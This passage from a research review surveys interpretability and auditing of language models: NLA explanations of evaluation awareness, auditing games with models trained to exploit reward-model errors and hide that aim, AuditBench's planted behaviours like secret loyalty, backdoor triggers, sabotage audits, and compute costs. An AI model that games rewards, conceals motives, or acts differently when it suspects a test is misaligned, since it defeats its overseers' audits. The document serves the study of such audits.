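The third is steering, which tests whether an explanation has anything to do with what the model does next. Claude was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's explanation suggested that it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation:

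$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}})$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended on "mouse" or "house", though the method worked cleanly only about half the time. This is good evidence that the rabbit part of the explanation was right. But the same explanation contained the line "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives as an example of invented text. A successful steering test therefore supports only the part of the explanation that was edited for the test.

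The researchers could test recurrence and deletion only on claims about the text, where anyone can look up the answer. Nobody knows whether either works as well on claims about what a model believes or intends, which auditors need to check.

### What Claude believes about being tested

The most important such claim so far is about evaluation awareness. According to Anthropic, NLA explanations indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. On seven evaluations, the explanations contained signs of awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, although the model never mentioned a test in any of them.

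Since nobody can observe the model's belief, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for indirect confirmation. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards and away from evaluation awareness, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The NLA measure generally moved in the expected direction, though some of the changes were within the noise. Šekrst and Geld accept that the measure tracks some real difference, but point out that a representation of artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way, even if the model did not believe it was being evaluated.

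The percentages mean little on their own. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 explanations mentioned a test. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would be counted by mistake. The measure can also undercount. In a blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the sample often missed the relevant sentences. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare one situation with another.

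### What a reader can add or miss

The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can draw conclusions that the subject model never drew. If an activation encodes that someone was born in 1950 and that the year is 2020, the verbalizer might write that the person is 70, even if the subject model never did the subtraction. A linear probe could hardly make this mistake. The risk probably grows with capability, since a stronger verbalizer can infer more from the same activation. Using stronger verbalizers to keep up with larger models may therefore also make the errors more convincing.

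An NLA's descriptions also depend on the layer it is trained on. In the hidden-motive experiment, descriptions from an NLA trained just before the model's midpoint included the motive, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way up included only some of the habits the motive produced. An auditor wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, and it did about as well as or better than the ordinary version on all their tests. This makes the choice of layer less important, but the reconstructor still rebuilds only one layer, so training may not reward the verbalizer for describing what the others contain.

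Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though other tools can detect it, and a reader that starts as a copy of that model could have the same limitation. The researchers call this worry speculative and say it hasn't obstructed their audits so far. However, an audit that missed something for this reason would look the same as one with nothing to find.

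### More training and better training

Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded the verbalizer for true claims and penalised it for false ones, using Claude Opus 4.8 to check each explanation against the text. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague, since vague claims are less likely to be wrong. Limiting it to the last 50 steps made claims about the text substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere, so the flat rate of confabulation is not a fixed property of NLAs. However, Claude can't check claims about the model's reasoning, and nobody has shown that those become more accurate too.

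Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 steps of training. After that, the NLA kept getting better at revealing secret words but got worse at identifying a book's period and at describing how the model had solved a maths problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. Space in an explanation is limited, so details that help the reconstructor may displace ones that help an auditor. Neither FVE nor the amount of training can therefore stand in for $g$, the exponent for how much better explainers become, without a separate test of what people learn from the explanations.

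Maths is a hard test because the model solves the problem in a single pass, without writing out its steps. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) asked whether NLAs for open models could reveal this reasoning, and concluded "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

No improvement so far has made it possible to tell from an NLA's explanation what caused a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct answer, and then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they tried to tell from the NLA's explanation whether the square was the reason. Neither longer training nor their changes to the method helped. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome* makes a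 similar observation. In the CHIVE tests by Karvonen and colleagues, a judge found an explicit statement of cause in the NLA's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the model's behaviour.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other circumstances. If so, a more capable reader wouldn't find that information either, and an auditor who wanted to know whether the square mattered would have to remove the square and run the model again.

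## AI agents that run whole interpretability investigations

An AI agent can run simple interpretability experiments without a person's help. Such an agent is a language model with tools for chatting with the model under study, reading its activations or searching its training data. The agent observes something odd, forms a hypothesis, chooses a tool, runs an experiment and revises the hypothesis. After repeating these steps enough times, it writes a report. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, trentbrick and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that looked inside a model and guessed that it recommended bottled water too often. The agent then checked the model's behavior and confirmed the guess.

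MAIA (2024), short for "multimodal automated interpretability agent", was an early agent of this kind and studied vision models. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, explain that such agents generate and edit images to find out what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron activates on photographs of dogs on grass. Those photographs alone don't show whether it represents dogs or grass. An agent can make a picture of a dog on snow and one of an empty lawn, then see which activates the neuron. An explainer that works from a fixed set of examples, as GPT-4 did in 2023, can't run this test.

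### A model with a planted motive

Researchers need a model with a known problem to find out whether an agent's report is right. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that uses such a model. Chatbots often get their rewards during training from a reward model, another AI that imitates human judgements of their answers. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

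The resulting model added chocolate to omelette recipes. It also exploited errors that the second stage of training had left out. The 52 errors are connected only by the model's belief that reward models make them, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it never to admit this aim.

Four teams who knew nothing about the training tried to explain the model's behaviour. Three succeeded, and each made its breakthrough by finding the documents about reward models. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

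One researcher on the best team found the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a prompt about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE latents until one led to the documents. Semantic search, which looks for text with a similar meaning, found the documents equally well from the same prompt without using the model, so the result doesn't show that the SAE extracted a secret from the model.

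SAEs did better at explaining why the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for the chocolate omelette returns only recipes. But some of the SAE latents active while the model wrote its recipe represented reward-model errors. The researchers turned these latents on and off and showed that the latents caused the model to add the chocolate.

### Agents play the same game

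In July 2025, Marks and colleagues had an agent play the game, letting it chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses and sometimes lost track of long investigations in a way a human auditor wouldn't. The researchers then ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, which raised the success rate to 42%.

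Pooling runs helps because different runs can start from different guesses. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 43% with four runs and 75% with ten. But the outer loop also has to identify which of several conflicting reports is right, and every extra run adds to the compute needed for an explanation.

The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one. Agents have a clear advantage over human teams because they can start each game without knowing the answer, whereas a human team can play only once. Marks and colleagues used many fresh runs to measure which tools mattered, and found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning.

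### Finding the motive without the training data

Auditors of a real model may not be able to rely on its training data, because the examples that caused a problem could be extremely rare, or no specific examples may be responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used the game again in May 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and the Claude 3.5 Haiku variant as the subject. In some runs, the auditor could also use an NLA. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data found the hidden motive 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

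In a typical success, the agent got the model to show one of its odd habits and ran the NLA on the model's reply. The NLA's explanations described the habit as an example of known reward-model biases. The NLA's training text didn't include the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the subject model, which had learned from them.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't reliably help, whatever other tools the agent had. In the 2025 work, agents could succeed with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. This time the researchers trained the SAE only on general text. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but agents found none for reward-model bias.

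The NLA helped agents connect the habits to a cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. The grading rules may also have favoured runs that used the NLA. To win, a report had to show that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon. The original rules gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so the researchers added a clause to accept it. The change seems fair, but it probably helped the NLA runs most.

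Agents sometimes did worse when they had more data to search. Those that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, did better than those that could search all the training data. The agents with full access assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

The 13% from 2025 and the 12 to 15% from 2026 are not directly comparable because the two studies used different auditor models, software to run them, grading rules and access to data. Agents may have improved a lot between the studies despite the similar scores, or not at all.

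Researchers also can't reuse a published game indefinitely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced this game. A newer auditor trained on that paper could name the motive without investigating.

### Testing a label before accepting it

InterpAgent, a system by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, looks for latents related to a given subject and works out what they represent, which is a narrower task than finding a hidden motive.

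If a user asks for features related to Spanish, InterpAgent records how strongly each latent activates on prompts in several languages and tests whether the activations are higher for Spanish. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, a test that wrongly accepts one irrelevant latent in a thousand would let through about 16 of them. InterpAgent therefore corrects for the number of tests and also requires the difference to be large enough to matter. A language model then screens the remaining candidates and rejects most of them. In a search for features related to Semitic languages, it kept 6 of 3,394.

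Next, InterpAgent refines the latent's label. It starts with a one-shot label based on the texts that activate the latent most strongly. It then writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent if the label is right and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and runs them through the subject model. It scores the label on seven metrics. Two are versions of the detection and fuzzing tests that Paulo and colleagues used. Others measure how far apart the activations are on the two sets of prompts, or use a model's judgment of how well the label fits. InterpAgent looks at the weakest scores, revises the label and tests it again. For example, one latent's original label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. The revised label added that the text was in informal French.

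The researchers allowed up to four revisions and ranked all the labels by their average position on the seven metrics. A revised label came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

These gains don't clearly show that revising a label improves it, because one original label competes with as many as four revised ones. If all five were equally good and their scores varied at random, a revised label would come first 80% of the time. If the revisions were almost identical to each other, the figure would be closer to 50%. The increase from weaker to stronger explainers is more encouraging for optimists, but each explainer was compared only with its own first attempt, and Claude 4 Sonnet on just 60 features.

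A more convincing test compared InterpAgent's findings with an independent answer. Researchers had examined one of OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers by hand and identified four neurons that help it close quotation marks in computer code. InterpAgent found two of the four in less than two minutes, using groups of prompts with different kinds of syntax. The manual analysis took about a day.

Refining a label costs about 34 times as much as writing it once, but with GPT-4o mini, refining still costs less than a cent per feature.

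### When good tools don't help the agent

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditing agent on a much wider range of planted problems. The researchers created 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained all 56 models not to confess.

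The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, kept a log of its observations and a list of candidate behaviours. At the end it narrowed the list to ten, and it succeeded if any of the ten was right. This test is lenient because a list of ten common faults might include the right one by luck.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the subject model. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. With this tool, a helper model wrote many different openings, and the subject continued them as plain text instead of replying as an assistant, which made the subject more likely to reveal what it had learned to hide.

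Interpretability tools helped the agent mainly on models that were easier to audit. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had been trained on documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The rate hardly changed on models trained on example conversations. On the models hardest to audit, tools that had worked elsewhere often made the agent less successful.

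An agent can fail even when a tool's output contains the right clue. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often used a good tool only five to ten times before going back to chatting with the target model. Agents also followed false leads, and sometimes saw the hidden behaviour but mistook it for an incidental quirk. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a fairly small model, so a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence. But in the CHIVE tests, where the agent was usually Claude Opus 4.8, interpretability tools gave no overall benefit. Barez and colleagues consider making such tools substantially useful to agents an open problem.

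### Better models make better investigators

The clearest evidence that interpretability agents improve with general capability comes from *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026), which tested how well ten agents could find the best latent for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filings. Every task used Gemma 2 9B as the subject model, and each dictionary had 131,072 latents. Agents could write their own test texts and see which latents the texts activated before submitting one latent per concept.

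Tan and colleagues scored the submitted latent in three ways and averaged the results:

| Score | What it measures | Best agent | Expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | How high the latent ranks among all latents on text about the concept, relative to the expert's choice | 75.4 | 100 |
| Activation | How well its activations separate text about the concept from other text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering | How much strengthening it makes the model write about the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
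| Overall | The average of the three | 65.8 | 85.6 |

Different agents led on different scores, but Kimi K3 was the best overall, just ahead of Claude Opus 5. The agents' overall ranking closely matched their ranking on a general index of AI capability, with a rank correlation of 0.8 (1 is a perfect match).

The agents were good at finding latents that respond to the right text, but much worse at finding ones that change what the model writes. This is partly due to the test, because agents could measure activations but couldn't try steering before they submitted an answer, and some of the experts' latents came from a public collection chosen for steering. The agents also often misread the results of their comparisons, though the comparisons themselves were sensibly designed.

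The correlation supports the view that agents get better at interpretability as their general capabilities improve. However, every agent studied the same model from 2024, so the benchmark can't show whether agents improve quickly enough to keep up with larger models.

### Strong agents, weaker subjects

Something close to an even match may have taken place in January 2026, when, as Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report, a human working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that openly sabotaged Anthropic's work and flagged neither of two benign ones, though the agent alone surfaced only one of the three. In most of the other tests, the explainer was clearly the more capable model:

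| System or test | Explainer | Subject model | Was the explainer stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA, 2024 | Multimodal agent | Vision models | Not comparable |
| Auditing game, July 2025 | Anthropic's investigator agent | Claude 3.5 Haiku variant | Presumably |
| Sabotage test, January 2026 | Human with an auditing agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 variants | Unclear |
| AuditBench, 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B variants | Yes |
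| Auditing game, May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude 3.5 Haiku variant | Yes |
| InterpAgent, May 2026 | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet | Mostly Gemma 2 models | Yes |
| SAEScientist-Bench, September 2026 | Ten agents, including Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 | Gemma 2 9B | Yes |

In each of these tests, the explainer was, or may have been, stronger than its subject. In the May 2026 game, the NLA was a copy of the subject model, but the agent that decided where to use the NLA and how to interpret its output was several generations newer.

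A developer auditing its most capable model doesn't have a stronger one to run the audit. To find out how much this matters, researchers could plant the same flaw in models of increasing ability and have one agent audit them all. If the agent's success rate fell steeply as the models approached its own ability, researchers couldn't reliably use results from weaker models to predict how well an agent would audit a frontier model.

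### Auditing without an answer key

When researchers plant flaws in a model, they know what an investigation should find. They have no such list of flaws for a real model. They can sometimes confirm what an investigation of a real model finds, as Anthropic did with Claude's unexpected replies in Russian, but they can't count the problems that the investigation missed.

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a problem had there been one. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden motive and that an agent never flags a model that has none. If the agent finds 13% of hidden motives, a clean report lowers the chance of one from 10% to about 8.8%. If it finds 42%, the chance falls to about 6.1%. If it found 95%, the chance would fall to 0.6%.

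Agents can also report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Success rates on AuditBench and the auditing game don't measure how often this would happen, because every model in those tests has a hidden behaviour.

Auditors would have to estimate the detection rate from games with planted flaws, which may be easier to find than real ones. The model in the auditing game had learned about its flaw from documents, and agents with an NLA won by discovering that the model recognised its own habits from those documents. In AuditBench, too, interpretability tools helped mainly with models that had learned from documents. A model that picked up the same habits from rewards alone might have no description of them for an NLA to find.

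## What share of compute interpretability would need

The growth model began with a made-up figure, in which a developer explains a model well enough for 1% of its training compute. Researchers have published enough costs to check whether a figure like that is realistic. The compute goes on five kinds of work:

| Work | What the compute pays for | When a developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | Running the subject model on text and saving what it computes | Once per subject model |
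| Training dictionaries | Fitting SAEs or transcoders to those activations | Once per layer |
| Labelling latents | Describing each latent and testing the description | Once per latent |
| Tracing circuits | Finding which latents cause which others | Once per prompt |
| Reading activations into text | Running an NLA | Once per activation |

### Collecting activations

Running a model on one token takes about two operations for each of its parameters, and training it on that token takes about six. If a developer trains a model on $D$ tokens and later runs it on $T$ tokens to record activations, the recording costs

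$$\frac{2T}{6D} = \frac{T}{3D}$$

of the training compute. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, recording activations for 10 billion costs about 0.03%. A single run produces the activations at every layer, provided the developer has somewhere to put them.

Storing activations is the harder part. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind built its first large collection of open SAEs. Activations for 8 billion tokens, at one place in one layer of a model with 9 billion parameters, took up about 110 terabytes. The team saved about 22 petabytes in all. Keeping the data on disk for 10 to 100 days was still at least ten times cheaper than running the models again. The team stored every number at 32-bit precision, and using 16 bits would have halved the space.

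Better software can also save a lot of time. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire modified an existing program for running large models quickly. The model processed existing text, so it could handle many tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. The program copied each activation to a spare area of GPU memory and moved it to disk in the background, without pausing the model.

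Each eight-GPU machine recorded activations for 14,000 tokens a second. Ten machines collected 3 billion activations from one layer in six hours, whereas a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week. The speedup makes research much more convenient, but it hardly changes the total compute needed, because collecting activations was already the part that used the least. By the formula above, collecting activations for 3 billion tokens takes 0.01% of the compute used to train a model on 10 trillion tokens.

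### Training dictionaries

Training an SAE takes six matrix multiplications per token. Two run the encoder and decoder, and four compute the gradients used to adjust them. With $n$ latents and activations of $d$ numbers, each multiplication takes about $2nd$ operations, so the total is about $12nd$ per token.

Nearly all latents are inactive on any given token, so most of this work is multiplying by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips the zeros in five of the six multiplications. The encoder still has to score every latent to find the active ones, so the saving is at most sixfold. They also had to split their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, into 512 parts that ran in parallel.

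To get a share, we need the training cost of the subject model too. A standard transformer layer has about $12d^2$ parameters, so training it takes about $72d^2$ operations per token. If the developer trains a dictionary of $n$ latents on $T$ tokens at every layer, the share is

$$\frac{12ndT}{72d^2D} = \frac{1}{6} \times \frac{n}{d} \times \frac{T}{D}$$

The number of layers cancels out, so the share depends only on how many times wider the dictionary is than the activation and on how much text the dictionary is trained on compared with the model.

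Suppose a model has activations of 10,000 numbers and trained on 10 trillion tokens. The cost of dictionaries for all its layers would be:

| Latents per layer | Tokens | Ordinary software | Skipping zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 10 billion | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| 10 million | 10 billion | 17% | 2.8% |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 17 times training | 2.8 times training |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1,700 times training | 280 times training |

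The last row matters for rare features. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens appears about ten times in 10 billion tokens, which is very little for an SAE to learn from, and about a thousand times in a trillion.

### Anthropic's judgement

In the limitations section of their 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues wrote that they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. They wrote that finding all the features in all the layers would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They considered this untenable and called for much more efficient algorithms.

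They had no estimate of how many features the model contained, so this was an informed judgement rather than a calculation. It is plausible, though, because if Olah's guess of more than a billion features is right, the last two rows of the table apply, and in both, interpretability takes more compute than training.

In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, Burget (2024) estimated that if every layer had an SAE 32 times as wide as the activation, training them all would take 32 times the compute of training the model, or at least 32 times the memory. Burget called this analysis naive, and it overstates the compute for dictionaries of that size. By the formula above, training them would take about five times the model's training compute if they saw every token the model had seen, and 0.5% of it if they saw a thousandth of those tokens. But a dictionary 32 times as wide as this activation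 has only 320,000 latents, and 32 times is probably too low for a dictionary with a latent for every feature.

The judgement also concerns complete interpretation, which few people now propose. With efficient software, a developer that wanted 10 million latents per layer would use a few per cent of its compute, a noticeable amount but one that a company could spare.

### The error curve for GPT-4

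The formula gives the price of a dictionary but not its quality. Gao and colleagues measured how the error falls as compute rises when each SAE gets the best number of latents for its budget. For one layer of GPT-4, they fitted

$$1 - \text{FVE} = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent on the SAE as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The plotted results run from about a billionth to a hundred-thousandth, so the last two rows below are extrapolations:

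| $C$ | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| 0.000000001 | 0.41 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.31 |
| 0.00001 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.15 |

On this curve, a dictionary for one layer would still leave about 15% of the variance unexplained even if it were trained with as much compute as OpenAI used to pretrain all of GPT-4.

The formula has a fixed part, 0.09, and a part that compute can reduce. Halving the reducible part takes

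$$2^{1/0.084} \approx 3{,}800$$

times as much compute. At $C = 0.00001$ the reducible part is about 0.147. Cutting it to 0.074 would take about 4% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, which a determined developer might accept for one layer. The next halving would take nearly 150 times the pretraining compute.

These compute estimates are very sensitive to the exponent. If it were 0.10, each halving would take about 1,000 times as much compute, and if it were 0.07, about 20,000 times. Researchers would need a precise exponent to set a compute budget, and a fit that stops at a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute is a poor basis for estimating it.

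The curve also conflicts with the same work's other formula, which is based on the number of latents. That formula has an error floor of about 0.20 with 32 active latents and about 0.16 with 512, so in either case it rules out an error of 0.15, however many latents there are in total. At least one of the two formulas must become inaccurate somewhere between the measurements and $C = 1$.

Gao and colleagues had a more basic doubt about the curve, and called this way of training SAEs "arguably unprincipled". A language model's loss measures something useful because people want its predictions. People want an SAE for its latents rather than its reconstructions, and a larger dictionary can reduce the reconstruction error without producing better latents. In the extreme case, an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation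 perfectly with a single active latent, but the latents wouldn't explain anything.

The alternative is to train each dictionary until it stops improving, however much compute that takes. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Since the compute per token also grows in proportion to $n$, the total grows as $n^{1.65}$, and ten times as many latents take about 45 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend must break eventually, because each latent would see less and less text. If the tokens had to grow in proportion to the latents, ten times as many latents would take 100 times as much compute. They already lacked the compute to train their 16-million-latent dictionary to this standard.

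### Whether larger models cost relatively more

The same quantities suggest how the share of compute for dictionaries might change with the size of the subject model. Suppose a developer trains a successor with 100 times as much compute, using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. If the model's depth and width grow in proportion, its activation vectors will have about 2.2 times as many dimensions. Suppose also that it has ten times as many features and needs ten times as many latents, which is a guess taken from the growth model.

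The dictionary is then about 4.6 times wider relative to the activation. What happens to the share depends on how much text the dictionary needs:

| Text for the larger dictionary | Change in the share |
|---|---|
| The same amount as before | Falls to about half |
| 4.5 times as much (growing as $n^{0.65}$) | Doubles |
| Ten times as much | Rises 4.6 times |

Goodfire's experience makes the first row look optimistic. According to Goodfire, tens of millions of tokens are enough to train useful SAEs for smaller models, but a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions. Larger models encode finer distinctions, so a dictionary must be trained on more varied text to capture them. This is practical advice from one company, not a measured exponent, but it suggests that training dictionaries will take a growing share of compute unless methods improve.

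Dictionary methods may well improve. Gao and colleagues suggested splitting a dictionary into many smaller ones and using only a few for each token, as mixture-of-experts models do with their experts. This would avoid much of the compute spent scoring every latent. If each token needed only a tenth of the dictionary, the reduction could more than offset a 4.6-fold rise, but only once.

### What real collections cost

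Gemma Scope is the best-documented case. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, or roughly $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The collection fully covers two models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which Google trained on 2 trillion and 8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that training took about $4.7 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The dictionaries therefore took about 13% as much compute as the two models, ignoring the few layers the collection covers of a larger model.

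That share is far above 1%, even though the SAEs were small. Those that Lieberum and colleagues trained for every layer had between about 16,000 and 131,000 latents. But much of the compute went into training multiple versions. The team trained most of its 400 or so SAEs at several levels of sparsity, so it released over 2,000 in total. A developer that needed only one version of each could probably manage with a fifth of the compute, or less than 3% of the compute used to train the models.

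A single dictionary doesn't take long to train. Eight of Google's chips processed 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for a dictionary with 131,000 latents. At that speed, they would process 8 billion activations in about a day.

The successor, Gemma Scope 2, is much larger and also has transcoders for every layer (*Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) says it stored about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as for the first collection, and trained more than a trillion parameters. These numbers can't be converted into a share of compute without knowing how much text each dictionary was trained on.

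### Labels and circuits

At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated, a million latents cost about $200 to label and $5,900 to check with the detection test. A model with 100 layers and 10 million latents in each would have a billion latents. Labelling them all would cost $200,000 and checking them $5.9 million, which together would add about 6% to a training cost of $100 million. With a billion latents in each layer, checking alone would cost almost $590 million.

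InterpAgent's revised labels cost up to a cent each with a small explainer, so labeling a billion latents would cost up to $10 million. A stronger explainer would presumably cost more.

Tracing circuits needs transcoders first. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) itemises the compute for a project on Gemma 3 4B, in hours on one H200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU:

| Work | GPU-hours |
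|---|---|
| Five sets of transcoders, each covering every layer | 140 |
| Runs and trials of settings on a single layer | 300 |
| Trials of settings for another type of transcoder | 225–350 |
| Tracing circuits | 65 |
| Other tests and a case study | about 165 |

The project used roughly 900 to 1,000 GPU-hours in total, of which the five finished transcoder sets account for only about 15%. It also used 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude to judge the results. Most of the compute went to finding the right settings and checking whether the transcoders were good. A developer that repeated an established recipe on each new model would avoid much of this, as long as the recipe kept working.

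If a model of this size trains on 4 trillion tokens, on GPUs that each sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, training takes about 67,000 GPU-hours. One set of transcoders, at 28 GPU-hours, would use 0.04% as much GPU time as training the model, and the whole project about 1.5%.

Cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues used in *Circuit Tracing*, have more parameters than ordinary transcoders. Each latent in an ordinary transcoder has one output direction, while each latent in a cross-layer transcoder needs one for its own layer's MLP and one for each later MLP. Latents therefore have 9.5 directions on average in an 18-layer model and 50.5 in a 100-layer model. Software that skips inactive latents avoids much of the extra computation, but the GPUs still have to hold all the directions in memory.

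The number of circuits could then matter more than the compute needed for the transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that one circuit took about three GPU-hours in its case study. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits. At that rate, a million circuits would take 3 million GPU-hours, about 45 times as much as training the model. The circuit in the case study explained the effect of a steering vector, and a graph for an ordinary prompt may take much less. Even at four GPU-minutes per circuit, though, a million circuits would take as much compute as training the model. Developers have enough compute to trace circuits for behaviours that worry them, but probably not for everything a model does.

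### Reading every activation

Training an NLA takes much less compute than training its subject model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours, excluding the warm start. It raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. At the speed assumed above, training a 27-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 million GPU-hours, so the reinforcement learning would add 0.05%. Separate NLAs for 60 layers would add about 3%.

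Using the NLA takes much more compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and the half that writes them is as large as the subject model, so reading one activation takes about 500 times as much compute as the subject model needed for that token. For a 10,000-token transcript, the NLA produces 5 million tokens of explanation at one layer, about as much text as 40 or 50 novels, and 300 million at 60 layers.

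The difference in GPU time is probably even greater, because a model can read a transcript's tokens together but has to write an explanation one token at a time, which is slower per token. Goodfire exploited this distinction for Kimi K2.

Other tools cost far less to run. For a model with 120 billion parameters and activations of 10,000 numbers, the cost of reading one layer compares with the cost of running the model like this:

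| Tool | Compute per token, relative to running the model |
|---|---|
| A probe for one property | Less than a ten-millionth |
| An SAE with 10 million latents | About 0.8 |
| An NLA | About 500 |

Running thousands of probes on every conversation would add negligible compute. A large SAE on one layer would nearly double the compute needed to run the model. The added compute is proportional to the number of latents, so an SAE with 100,000 latents would add under 1%.

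Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to apply an NLA to every token during a production model's reinforcement learning. Even for a single transcript, they find reading every token impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and transcripts in real audits are often longer. Developers therefore have to be most sparing with the tools that give the most readable explanations.

### Sampling instead of full coverage

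If a developer added 10% to the compute used to run a model, an NLA could read one token in 5,000 at one layer. Whether that is enough depends on what the developer wants to find out.

An auditor can estimate what share of a dictionary's latents have accurate labels by testing 1,000 latents chosen at random. The result will usually be within about three percentage points of the true share, whether the dictionary has a million latents or a billion, so the compute needed doesn't grow with the number of features. A developer could use this test to learn how many of the labels to trust with fairly little compute, though it can't detect features that the dictionary has missed.

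Random samples usually miss rare kinds of latents. If one latent in a billion represents a dangerous trigger, a random sample of a million latents has a 0.1% chance of including it.

The same problem arises within a single transcript. In their work on evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens per transcript. If a model writes 5,000 tokens and a suspicion shows in 50 of them, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 290 tokens, or 6% of the transcript. If the suspicion shows in only five tokens, that rises to about 2,250, almost half of the transcript, so sampling saves much less.

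Sampling more tokens doesn't always help. In the blackmail test, where the NLA detected less awareness of being tested than the model openly expressed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at tokens right beside the sentences in which the model mentioned a test. The NLA's explanations for those tokens didn't mention a test. A larger sample would therefore have missed some of the same awareness while using more compute.

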